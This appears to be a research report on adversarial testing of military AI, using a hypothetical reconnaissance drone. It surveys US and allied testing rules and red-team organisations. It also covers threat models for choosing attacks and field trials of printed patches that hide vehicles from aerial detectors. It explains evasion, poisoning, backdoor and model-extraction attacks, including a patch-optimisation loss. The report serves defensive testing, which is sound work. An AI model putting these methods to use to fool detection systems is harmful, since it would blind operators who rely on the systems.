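| The attacks in paragraph 3.4, access to models, withheld data | Manual 5000.101 | The operational test director for programmes on the oversight list; on a plain reading of the strategy, also the board |
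| Realistic testing of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The department, which must tell Congress about any waiver |
| A policy on AI security that includes testing standards | Statute (section 1512) | Congress; the department chooses the standards |
| Deployment of new models within 30 days | Strategy | The Secretary |

Congress therefore requires an operational test for a major weapon, but the requirement that the test include poisoning or evasion attacks comes from a manual. A waiver could remove the attacks and leave the test in place. For a small drone outside the major programmes, even the operational test may be required only by policy. The strategy makes no exception for rules written by the operational test office, but it is uncertain whether a board under the research chief could waive them. The office has its own legal mandate but has lost much of its staff.

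A waiver of the manual would also attract less attention than a waiver of the directive, since the 30-day notice to Congress covers only the directive. The strategy does not require the board to publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether the board has ever set aside an adversarial test.

The board has less to waive for generative AI, because Manual 5000.101 already excludes most of the models that the department wants within 30 days. A programme can therefore field a language model without testing it against the manual's attacks or asking for an exception.

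### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, covers AI across defence and intelligence. It orders agencies to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and it also requires "rigorous security and functionality measures, including testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive turn from cautious governance to fast adoption, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts it as one of two directives that make the administration's approach more careful.

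The text defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions, but the definition does not mention an enemy. The text also proposes joint red-team exercises with AI companies. These are optional and meant to protect the companies' models, for example against extraction by rivals, so they would not necessarily test a weapon. An AI test range depends on funding from Congress.

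Two provisions could help testers more directly. The memorandum requires contracts or other measures to prevent a company from materially changing a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a supplier could update a model after a red team had tested it, and the test report would describe a model no longer in use. The White House also gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. If those methods include attacks on generative models, they could fill the largest gap in Manual 5000.101. White House officials will review the methods before any publication, which the memorandum calls for only "where appropriate".

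The memorandum also gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The update was still pending when Tan (2026) wrote *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* in late July, and no new version appears to have come out since. A revision could strengthen the directive's testing requirement by naming attacks, or drop the reference to an adapting enemy. Congress may also set requirements, as a Senate panel has approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

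### Britain and NATO

Britain's nearest equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose first part the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It is much broader than Manual 5000.101, covering how the ministry develops, buys and uses AI. It also puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022, one of which is that AI systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The British approach focuses on making senior officers for responsible AI in each part of the ministry accountable for showing that systems are dependable, whereas the American manual focuses on what testers must do to them. These officers can require rigorous adversarial testing of any kind of AI, including generative models, but the quality of that testing depends heavily on whether they know what to ask for.

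NATO has principles and plans for testing AI but no binding rule. Its 2021 AI strategy commits members to testing the safety, security and robustness of AI throughout its life, and in 2022 the alliance set up a Data and AI Review Board to work on a certification standard. A revised strategy in 2024 called for an alliance-wide network for testing AI. Members still buy and approve most of their own weapons, so an ally considering the American drone would have to judge the American tests for itself. A statement that the drone had passed testing under Manual 5000.101 would be of little use unless the ally also knew which attacks the testers tried, what access they had to the model, and how much time they had.

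## Who plays the enemy?

A programme manager who needs someone to attack the drone in a test can turn to government testers, military hackers, research centres or the company that built it. These groups differ in what they know how to attack and in who can overrule them.

| Tester | Answers to | Usual target | Public record on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test agencies | Leaders of their own service | The whole system and its crew | A duty under Manual 5000.101, but no clear public case of an attack on a model |
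| Certified cyber red teams | Their own service or agency | Networks and computers | Mostly training and preparation |
| Army Threat Systems Management Office | The Army's acquisition branch | Equipment in development | No clear public case |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | The research and engineering chief | Models and data | Has organised attacks on language models |
| NSA AI Security Center | The National Security Agency | AI systems that need protection | Mostly written guidance |
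| Contractors | Their own management | Their own models | Seldom published |
| Research centres | Government sponsors | Research models | Published attacks on image models |

Each service has an operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, that reports to the service's leaders so that the office buying the weapon can't soften the findings. These agencies usually bring in a red team for the cyber part of a test.

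Research centres have the clearest public record of attacking models. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, printed patterns designed to fool object detectors, placed them in public spaces and released more than 1,000 photographs of them. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote software that plants backdoors in models so that researchers can practise finding them. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University set up a mainly defensive team in 2023 to handle AI security incidents. These projects show skill, but a research model is an easier target than a weapon operated by its crew on a test range. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, hopes to move beyond research models with SABER, a programme to build a red team for battlefield AI.

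The Chief Digital and AI Office has had outsiders attack language models intended for military medicine, and it funds software that lets testers run standard attacks on image models. It is awkwardly placed to judge AI systems, though, because since August 2025 it has reported to the research and engineering chief, who is responsible for getting AI into service quickly. The NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, mostly publishes advice on protecting AI, often written with allied agencies.

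The Army's Threat Systems Management Office has a cyber red team that concentrates on equipment the Army is still buying. The office also supplies imitation enemy equipment for tests. Separately, the Army requested $10.1 million for fiscal year 2025 to look for cyber weaknesses in its weapon platforms, according to HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

### Permission to attack

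A cyber red team breaks into live military networks, so it needs proof of competence and explicit permission. Under a 2013 Joint Staff procedure, the NSA examined a team's skills and methods and certified it. US Strategic Command then accredited the team to work on the Pentagon's networks, a role that US Cyber Command later took over.

DoD Instruction 8585.01 now governs these teams. According to ExecutiveGov, the instruction sets out how the department validates a team's qualifications and who evaluates the risks of an attack.

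A certified team still needs approval for each job. A network's owner may worry that an attack will interrupt real operations. On sensitive networks, approval can take so long that the Pentagon's operational test office has stepped in to speed it up. The Missile Defense Agency worked out its own approval process with the test office before letting red teams begin a long campaign against missile defence systems.

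This system suits attacks on computers. A team can pass without anyone who can calculate a pattern that fools an image model. The Pentagon appears to have no equivalent certificate for attacks on AI. A machine-learning specialist can attack a copy of the drone's model in a laboratory but has no authority to touch the network that delivers the model to the drone. A test that covers both kinds of attack will probably need a mixed team.

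### Attacking during an exercise

The Cyber Assessment Program may be the largest regular user of these red teams in testing. The operational test office has run it since fiscal year 2003 on the orders of Congress. The program pays for red teams to attack combatant commands (the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a type of mission) during their major exercises, and for analysts from the test agencies and research centres to measure the results.

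In 2023, three red teams spent about six months working their way into networks in several parts of the world before the exercises Pacific Sentry and Turbo Challenge, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for that year. Intelligence on real hackers determined their targets. In these long campaigns, the red teams look for weak points, gain wider privileges and move between systems, then hand their access to the team playing the enemy in the exercise.

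During the exercise, a cyber specialist on the enemy side works out the military effect of each break-in. If the red team takes over a fuel-ordering system, for example, the specialist might estimate how many aircraft would stay on the ground, and the exercise controllers can add this effect to the scenario. Afterwards the programme writes a classified report and helps the command fix the weaknesses.

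Most of these attacks test forces and networks already in service, so their number does not show how many weapons were tested before purchase. But some test a system while its developers can still change it. In fiscal year 2025 the programme made six assessments of the Joint Fires Network, which connects sensors to weapons across the services. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says they exposed potential vulnerabilities early enough for the developers to start fixing them.

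The programme carried out 54 events in fiscal year 2018, according to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, and 45 in 2021, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*. Its later lists of events are more detailed:

| Fiscal year | All events | Effects on missions during exercises | Listed as AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 49 | 13 | 0 |
| 2023 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2024 | 78 | 15 | 2 |
| 2025 | 72 | 16 | 1 |

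The totals overstate the growth in enemy play. The 2023 list leaves out the long campaigns, which the other lists include. Without those campaigns, the totals are 43, 50, 70 and 66. The biggest increase was in assessments of America's own offensive cyber and other non-kinetic weapons, from 2 in 2022 to 12 in 2025. Exercises in which the programme measured the effect of an attack on a mission rose only from 13 to 16.

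The AI work has mainly been preparation. The programme set up a working group on AI in 2022. In 2023 it held the first of a series of tabletop exercises on one technology and arranged a permanent test range for AI. It also began working with the Chief Digital and AI Office to obtain models for red teams to practise on. In October 2024 it took part in an event at a Navy centre in Crane, Indiana, that paired attacking and defending AI systems, and over the following year it hosted three more working groups. Several organisations had asked for help assessing AI in fiscal year 2026. These steps are useful, but after four years the public reports still contain no figure for how often a red team fooled a military model.

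### Too few attackers

The operational test office (DOT&E) has complained of a shortage of red teams for most of a decade. Its *Cybersecurity* report for fiscal year 2017 described a continuing shortage of certified teams that could portray realistic threats. By 2019 the office saw a widening gap between its red teams and foreign states' hackers. Its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* report for 2022 said that private companies were hiring away many of the best operators with high salaries and remote work.

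The next two years' reports used almost identical language. Red teams were "under-staffed and under-resourced", they had lost many experienced operators, and recovery would take many years. DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) mentions one modest improvement, a tool that automatically records red teams' actions and cuts the work of mapping them by an estimated 50%. The 2025 report again called for more resources. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, also for 2025, adds that cyber test teams need more people who understand AI-based attack and defence, and that the office plans to study the effects of recent staff cuts.

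The complaint is credible because it has persisted under several directors and administrations. But the office funds red teams and wants to fund more, and the programme's chapters from 2022 to 2025 give no figures for vacant posts or refused requests. Congress ordered a separate review of the teams, and the department's chief information officer surveyed their capabilities and reported back.

In 2025 the red teams also found it harder to get into networks and stay there. Defences may have improved. In at least two commands in 2022, defenders had secured their headquarters networks so well that red teams could not move around them even when the programme gave them access. Or the red teams may have fallen behind, so that a foreign intelligence service would still get in. Finding out which is true requires sending a better team against the same network, which is difficult when better teams are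 scarce.

### Building a believable enemy

An opposing force also needs equipment. The Pentagon can seldom obtain a rival's newest radar, so testers use a *surrogate*, a physical or digital imitation. The Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA), which the operational test office and the Defense Intelligence Agency set up in 2000, oversees much of this work.

Imitating an enemy system starts with intelligence on how it works and how the enemy uses it. Captured or purchased foreign equipment can fill gaps in that intelligence, because engineers can take it apart and measure it. In 2025 a Pentagon test centre recorded the light and heat from threat rocket motors as they burned on the ground, using instruments at several distances and angles. The measurements will go into computer models of missiles, which testers can then use to check an aircraft's warning system without firing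 at the aircraft.

Engineers then build the surrogate and check it. *Verification* establishes whether it works as designed. *Validation* estimates how far it differs from the real threat. *Accreditation* is an official decision that the surrogate is good enough for a particular test. A radar simulator might be fine for testing whether a pilot notices a warning light but useless for testing a jammer, if the real radar changes frequency when jammed and the simulator doesn't. Many newer simulators are therefore closed-loop, meaning that they react to what the system under test does.

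In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E's Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA) supported 14 validation efforts and completed more than 50 detailed models that react in this way. Its database describes over 2,000 threat imitations, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment.

The US military still has serious gaps in its ability to imitate enemy forces. The Navy has no mobile target that accurately imitates a diesel-electric submarine, and recent programmes to protect its ships with electronic warfare had only two validated threat models for their operational tests. The Army has no fighter aircraft of its own to play the enemy against its air-defence sensors. The operational test office says rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated models of them.

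AI makes surrogates harder to validate because they have to look right to a machine. Suppose the testers' inflatable tanks look convincing in daylight but stay cold, whereas a real tank has a hot engine. The testers add a thermal camera to the drone, the decoys stop working, and the testers conclude that the problem is solved. But an enemy could defeat the camera by putting a heater in each decoy. Training can cause another problem. If the developer trains the drone's model on film from the test range, the model may learn to identify decoys by the seams on the American ones, and score well in tests even if it can't recognize an enemy's decoys.

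TETRA has begun to deal with enemies that use AI. It reviewed 38 projects on AI in electronic warfare, wrote 19 reports, and is developing models of AI-driven threats for use in tests. It also worked on plans to test an Army autonomous vehicle against lasers aimed at its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light. A validated library of patterns that fool image models would be a natural next step, though each pattern might need revision whenever the target model changed.

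### When the enemy is too weak

A weak opponent can make a poor system look safe. Suppose each panel design has a 1% chance of fooling the drone's model, independently of the others. A test team that tries three designs has about a 3% chance of finding one that works. An enemy who tries 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300). The test team would usually report that the panels failed, so the army would buy the drone and later lose track of the enemy's tanks.

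Exercises weaken the enemy on purpose, because commanders use them to train thousands of people and a red team that shut down the headquarters on the first morning would ruin the training. In 2022, ten years after the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered realistic cyber conditions in all major exercises, the operational test office (DOT&E) found that most exercises allowed some cyber attacks but seldom allowed attacks that would put leaders and operators under real strain. It had little data on whether forces could keep fighting against an advanced attacker. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* had warned in 2019 that such weak play could give people a "false sense of confidence". By 2025 commands still limited attacks to controlled, low-impact effects, though many had become more willing to include them.

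Secrecy further weakens the imitation of the enemy, because intelligence agencies classify what they know about the most advanced attackers so highly that many test teams can't see it. The programme has tried to get round the limits on exercises with wargames, in which commanders work through the consequences of severe cyber attacks on paper. Wargames can show whether a commander has a backup plan, but they don't test whether the equipment it depends on, such as a backup radio, works.

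In its *Executive Summary* for fiscal year 2024, DOT&E lists failure to test against all relevant threats, including cyber and electronic ones, among its reasons for judging some acquisition tests inadequate or only partly adequate.

### Allied testers

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory carries out and commissions research on military AI, including its weaknesses. It is also a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced in November 2024 with £8.22 million of public money. Other partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ and the Alan Turing Institute, which researches AI. LASR's published plans cover research on threats to AI and do not give it a formal role in testing weapons before purchase.

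France offers a clearer case of people attacking a model. In 2023 its defence procurement agency held a contest in which teams had to work out which pictures a developer had used to train an image model. They also had to find sensitive aircraft pictures that a second model had supposedly "unlearned". A team from the French defence company Thales won. The contest showed that deleting training pictures may not protect them, but the models were prepared for it. In 2024 the defence ministry created an AI agency, AMIAD, which has the engineers and computing power to both build and test models, so it may have to judge its own work.

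NATO's main contribution is in cyber training. The alliance's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Estonia, runs Crossed Swords, an exercise in which red-team operators from different countries practise attacking together. The exercise increases the number of trained operators, but they mostly attack networks and other infrastructure.

In 2023, under the AUKUS partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, testers in South Australia exposed British and American robotic vehicles to electronic attack, lasers and interference with satellite navigation. These attacks targeted the vehicles' ability to sense and communicate, so they also tested how the autonomous software handled bad information.

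Allies can share an opposing force, which helps when equipment is expensive. An ally that helps design the test also knows how strong the simulated enemy was. The United States has agreed to send a small jet carrying missile simulators to play the enemy against Canadian warships. It also runs electronic-warfare trials with Australia, Britain and Canada. In one trial in 2025, the partners analysed how their aircraft and countermeasures would fare against an advanced air-defence system.

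### Independence or inside knowledge?

The drone's developer could probably find the drone's weaknesses fastest, because it has the weights, the training pictures and the engineers who remember which shortcuts they took. But it wants to sell the drone, and it is likely to try attacks it already knows how to stop. An outside team has less reason to hold back, but may spend most of its time learning how the system works.

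A red team's independence is of little use without access to the system it is meant to test, as the Pentagon's experience with commercial cloud computing shows. In 2022 its contracts did not let red teams attack the parts of the cloud that suppliers owned. By 2023 both new contracts and a new law required such tests, and Inside Defense reported that NSA hackers would attack suppliers' systems. The operational test office completed two assessments of one supplier's security design that year. Yet it reported in January 2025 that the department was still moving critical data to commercial clouds without running its own realistic tests. Language models that run on a supplier's servers could easily end up in use without such tests too.

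Working with the developer also has advantages. In purple teaming, red teams share what they find with defenders, who sometimes fix a problem almost immediately. But if the developer knows every attack in advance, nobody learns whether the system would have resisted a surprise attack.

Running the tests in a set order can reduce this conflict. An independent team could first attack the drone with only what an enemy might have, such as a captured airframe and public documents. It would then try again with the model and the developer's help, but would still have the final say over which attacks to use. If the first attack fails and the second succeeds, the buyer learns that the drone's safety depends on keeping its model secret. Reversing the order would spoil the test with limited information, because the attackers couldn't forget what they had learned.

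## How do testers decide which attacks to try?

Testers can't try every attack on a model. In its guidebook on testing AI during development, the Department of Defense accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change their outputs. Test teams therefore start with a *threat model*, a description of the enemy they will imitate, and drop the attacks that this enemy could not or would not make.

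### Describing the enemy

A threat model for AI describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out standard terms for all but the budget.

The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An attack on *availability* stops a system working or slows it down. An attack on *integrity* makes it give the answers the attacker wants, and an attack on *privacy* reveals something about the model or its training data. Hiding tanks from the drone is an attack on integrity, and copying the drone's model is an attack on privacy. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds *misuse*, in which an attacker gets around restrictions the developer built in.

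Testers choose attacks partly by how much they assume the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to submit inputs and see the results. A *gray-box* attacker is somewhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but recommend white-box tests for finding out how a system would fare against the worst possible enemy. The attacker may also know about the defences. Researchers have often tested new defences only against weak attacks, and one team got past 13 such defences by tailoring its attacks to each one.

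**Access.** The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities, including control over the training data, the source code or the inputs a model receives in use, and the ability to query the model. Some attacks need more than one. To use the orange-triangle backdoor, an enemy must get doctored pictures into the training data and later paint the triangle on a tank.

**Budget** includes money, time, skill and the number of queries an attacker can make. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can fool a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers may not bother with such methods. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it, using simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. A red team that tries only calculated patterns leaves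 out simpler methods that an army is more likely to use, such as mud or netting.

### What the catalogues supply

Catalogues of known attacks help a team look beyond its own experience. The best known is MITRE's ATLAS, which divides an attack into *tactics*, the attacker's aims at each step, and *techniques*, the ways of achieving them. It also includes case studies from real incidents and research. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, two of the tactics are specific to AI: gaining access to a model, and preparing the attack, for example by training a copy of the model to practise on. In September 2025, ATLAS added a label for the strength of the evidence behind each technique, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting.

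ATLAS is most useful for working out the order of steps in an attack, while the NIST taxonomy is better for checking whether a particular enemy could carry the attack out, because it links each attack to the access required. The taxonomy, which is voluntary, also numbers each type of attack, so two test teams can tell whether they tried the same one, and describes defences and their weaknesses.

The Pentagon's main public list of threats is in its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which "heavily relies on ATLAS". The guide sorts threats by stage of the system's life and matches them to security controls. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), takes a similar approach using NIST standards.

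The Pentagon's guide lists 23 threats to AI systems in use, including evasion, floods of junk data and access to the physical environment. The list mixes different kinds of entries, since "Full Model Access" is a level of access and "Verify Attack" is a step in an attack. The guide gives a single paragraph of countermeasures for all 23, which are ordinary cyber protections such as encryption, scanning and monitoring.

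The guide is therefore more useful for deciding what to protect than for planning an attack. Manual 5000.101 comes closer to a method for choosing attacks, because it requires a mission-based risk assessment to inform the scope of operational testing. A new edition of the Pentagon's cyber test guidebook gives more detailed advice, with appendices on threat assessment and attack surfaces (CSIAC, 2025), but the public can't read it because the department keeps it on a restricted site.

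### Choosing attacks on the drone

The planning team first lists the points where an enemy could interfere with the reconnaissance drone, from the collection of training pictures to the operator's screen.

| Attack point | What an enemy could do | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Public websites that supply pictures | Post tanks captioned as farm machinery | An internet connection |
| Labelling subcontractor | Add wrong labels or a backdoor trigger | An insider or a break-in |
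| Ready-made model and code libraries | Hide a backdoor in the weights or code | A hold over a supplier |
| Training computers | Steal or alter the model | A break-in |
| Monthly model update | Replace the model file | A break-in |
| Scene in front of the camera | Use panels, netting, decoys or smoke | Presence on the battlefield |
| Captured drone | Query the model and train a copy | One working drone |
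| Video and navigation links | Jam or fake the signals | A transmitter |
| Operator's screen | Remove boxes, or add false ones | A break-in, or many decoys |

Suppose intelligence analysts expect an enemy who wants its tanks to go unreported. It has recovered one working drone and has a small software team, but it can't break into American networks. A cyber red team will test the break-ins separately. The planners consider four other attacks:

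- patterned panels that hide a tank;
- mislabelled pictures on public websites;
- an *energy-latency* attack, which uses inputs that take the model unusually long to process;
- *membership inference*, which reveals whether a particular picture was in the training data.

The planners discard the energy-latency attack because a laboratory check shows that even the most demanding scene delays the boxes by only a fifth of a second. They also discard membership inference, because the enemy would gain almost nothing from learning that the developer trained the model on a photograph from a public website. They would keep that attack if the pictures came from a secret satellite.

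The mislabelled pictures need a laboratory test, in which the developer retrains copies of the model with more and more of them until it stops recognising the new tank. The panels need a flight test. Because the manual also requires interrogation and extraction, the planners include both in the flight test by having the attackers query a captured drone, train a copy of its model and design the panels on the copy. The entry in the test plan might look like this:

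| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | Evasion (NISTAML.022), using panels designed on an extracted copy of the model (NISTAML.031) |
| Attackers | Four people with six weeks, one captured drone and at most 50,000 queries, but no weights or design documents |
| Conditions | Three panel designs on one type of tank, in daylight. The drone flies in pairs of passes, one over plain panels and one over patterned panels, in random order. The crew doesn't know which is which. |
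| Valid pair | The crew reports the tank with plain panels, and weather and radio links are similar on both passes |
| Measure | Share of valid pairs in which the crew misses the tank with patterned panels. Testers also record whether the model drew a box. |
| Stopping rule | For each design, stop after 10 missed tanks or 30 valid pairs, whichever comes first |

The testers include plain panels because any panel changes a tank's outline, and they want to measure the effect of the pattern alone. They set the limit at 30 pairs because a design that worked one time in ten would have only about a 4% chance of failing in all 30 (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). Thirty failures are therefore good evidence that the design is weak in these conditions.

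Ten missed tanks are enough to show the developer that there is a problem, and stopping there frees range time for the next design. The test could still take 180 valid passes. Testers should set the stopping rule before the first flight, because the people running a programme that is short of money will be tempted to stop after one morning of good results.

### Is this a job for hackers?

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming and that the two communities should merge. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All of the AI papers and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. But none of the AI papers reported planning the test with the system's owner, scanning for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software. Military red teams publish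 little, so practice may be less divided than the literature.

According to Sinha and colleagues, AI red teams often lack a realistic picture of the attacker, formal rules of engagement, agreed ways to disclose what they find, and well-maintained tools. Cyber red teams need methods for faults that appear only in rare situations and nobody can trace to a line of code. They are also accustomed to weaknesses that a small code change can fix, but many weaknesses in AI have no known fix.

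The main argument for merging AI red-teaming with cyber red-teaming is that attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or the software around it. Cyber red-teaming has also expanded to cover new technologies before, including cloud services and internet-connected devices.

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI has the same kinds of weaknesses as software, even if the systems themselves differ in kind, and that imitating an attacker means looking at the whole system. They are responding to the view that AI is different in kind from software and that forcing it into the structures of cybersecurity would stifle a fast-changing field.

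That reply works well for a chatbot but less well for a weapon. An enemy can reach the drone's model through light and heat without touching a computer, so the relevant skills include camouflage and optics. The evidence needed is also different, because an intruder may need a break-in to work only once, whereas a panel that works on one pass in thirty is nearly useless to a tank crew. Measuring how often a panel works takes a designed trial with controls and repeated flights, which is closer to a test range's work than a hacking team's.

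Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed, for generative AI, to a search for flaws in models. They want teams from several disciplines to examine the whole system, including its users, throughout its life. Such a team might ask whether commanders should rely on the drone at all when the enemy knows it is overhead.

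Cyber red-teaming still seems the best source of procedures, because rules of engagement and careful threat models are useful whatever the target. Sinha and colleagues also recommend randomised tests and varied environmental conditions, which makes their proposal more like a range trial. But merging the two communities wouldn't bring in all the experts the drone test needs. Specialists in camouflage and electronic warfare should also help choose the attacks, because otherwise the plan will probably favour attacks launched from a computer.

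### Attacks missing from the catalogues

A team that tests the drone only against the attacks in a catalogue can miss any that nobody had reported or imagined when it was written. Catalogues also go out of date quickly. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025 and about 101 by the May 2026 release, so a test plan based on the older version could miss around a third of the newer list. Vassilev and colleagues describe their taxonomy as a starting point, and the Department of Defense describes its threat tables the same way.

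The lists also lean towards commercial software. MITRE (2026) reports that its recent expansion of ATLAS covered language models and AI agents, which act with little human supervision. The ATLAS cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe involve malware detectors and an email filter. Armies have good reason to keep secret how an enemy fooled their sensors, so the shortage of military cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

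The catalogues include physical deception. The NIST taxonomy covers stickers that make a model misread road signs, and it lists radar, infrared and lidar images as possible targets. But the catalogues contain little about older tricks such as netting and inflatable decoys, which can fool both people and models, or about combining an attack on a model with jamming.

Combinations of attacks matter because one attack can remove the defence against another. Suppose the drone's crew reports 18 of 20 tanks in normal conditions, 15 when the enemy jams the video link, and 12 when the tanks carry patterned panels. If the two effects added up, the crew would report 9 tanks under both attacks. But the real figure might be 4, because the crew may have been finding some of the hidden tanks by studying the raw video, which jamming ruins. To find out, testers need to fly all four conditions: no attack,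 jamming alone, panels alone, and both together.

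## Do attacks on AI work outside the laboratory?

The security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", according to *SABER*, DARPA's web page for its battlefield red-team programme. Researchers have been fooling AI models by altering their inputs since at least 2014, but DARPA says nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

DARPA was making the case for a new programme, and an army that had hidden its vehicles from an enemy's drones would have no reason to announce it. Still, published experiments with full-size vehicles are rare, and the best-documented ones had conflicting results.

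### Making a pattern that hides a car

Many detectors assign each possible object in an image an *objectness* score between 0 and 1, a measure of confidence that something is there. They discard anything that scores below a threshold, such as 0.5. To hide a car, an attacker has to push its score below the threshold.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, designed their attack with full knowledge of the detector. They photographed a street from the tenth floor of a building and a car park from a drone, then digitally pasted a block of random colours onto the cars. A computer adjusted the block's pixels step by step, on one photograph after another, to lower the detector's highest score in the image, while leaving the detector itself unchanged.

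A pattern made this way might work from only one exact viewpoint. The computer therefore varied the block at random each time, changing its size, brightness and contrast, rotating it by up to 20 degrees, and adding simulated rain, fog or snow to the scene. This method, called *expectation over transformation*, is meant to produce a pattern that works on average across these variations.

The pattern also has to survive printing, so the computer minimises three things at once:

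L(P) = S + δN(P) + γV(P)

P is the pattern and S is the highest objectness score in the image. N measures how far the colours are from ones a printer can reproduce, and V measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. The weights δ and γ set how much printability and smoothness count. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried different values of γ on stored images. With no smoothness term, their pattern lowered objectness scores by 33%. A moderate weight increased the reduction to about 80%, but a very heavy one cut it to 47% because the pattern had faded into nearly a single colour.

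The attacker then prints the pattern, puts it on or around a real car, and films the car from above.

### What distance does to a pattern

Distance removes most of a pattern's detail. A printed sheet 1.2 metres wide covers only 8 by 8 pixels in an aerial image where each pixel spans 15 centimetres, and 4 by 4 in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. A pattern designed as a grid of 160 by 160 pixels would appear as a few blurred patches of colour. *EVD4UAV* (2024) found that smaller patterns generally worked less well, especially from higher altitudes.

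The attacker also can't control where the drone flies or how sunlight hits the paper. Dust and branches may cover part of the pattern, and a sheet laid beside a vehicle is useless once the vehicle drives away.

Some tests described as physical leave out most of these problems. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) used a model car with a two-centimetre pattern on its roof, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) used model aircraft. Scale models are an inexpensive way to check whether a pattern survives printing and photography, but they provide little evidence of whether it would work against a drone 60 metres up on a windy day.

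### A street in Australia and a ranch road in California

Du and colleagues tested two designs on real cars. One was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, and the other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. In one example, the strips cut a car's score from 0.914 to 0.288. Roof sheets cut the scores of two other cars from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed all three cars.

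Woo and Lee give fuller field results, based on 7,351 video frames of three cars. Their table credits Du and colleagues, and the sites, heights and pattern sizes match those in Du's earlier experiment, so the field data appear to come from that experiment rather than an independent trial. Woo and Lee add new tests on stored images for comparison.

| Pattern and site | Average fall in score, stored images | Average fall in score, field |
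|---|---:|---:|
| Roof sheet, street | 73% | 66–80% |
| Strips on the ground, street | 86% | 25% and 57% |
| Roof sheet, car park | Not tested | 25–79% |

The strips did best on stored images but much worse in the street, where the roof sheet lost little or no effectiveness. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof sheet moves with it. The comparison is rough because the two columns use slightly different measures and probably different printed patterns.

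A lower score also doesn't always hide the car. A car whose score drops 25% from 0.9 still scores about 0.67, so the detector would report it.

Part of the effect comes from covering the car at all. On stored images, the detector's mean average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 56% for bare cars. It fell to 20% with a sheet of random colours on the roof and to 6% with the calculated pattern, so the random sheet caused a drop about 70% as large as the pattern did. The field tests also compared patterned cars with bare ones, so their figures include this effect too.

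Even the stored-image results are mixed on whether training a pattern with simulated weather helps. Woo and Lee conclude that it doesn't, because patterns trained this way lowered objectness scores less. But the same patterns reduced mean average precision more in all six comparisons.

The second experiment, reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), tested printed patterns placed on the roof of a Jeep and beside its route. A drone filmed the Jeep, mostly from about 120 metres, as it drove around a desert property in California. The researchers ran four versions of a detector on the footage and, in 22 videos, did not find a single frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

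The same patterns had been very effective on a computer. Pasting in the larger one cut mean average precision from 45% to zero for one version of the detector and from 71% to 2% for another. The patterns also worked when the researchers pasted them digitally into the desert footage, and printed copies partly worked in close-up phone photographs. This suggests that the problem was the view from the air, and above all the scale. The researchers had trained one pattern on satellite images in which it would have been 48 metres wide, then printed it at 1.2 metres. In one digital example, shrinking the pattern by about a tenth cancelled the attack.

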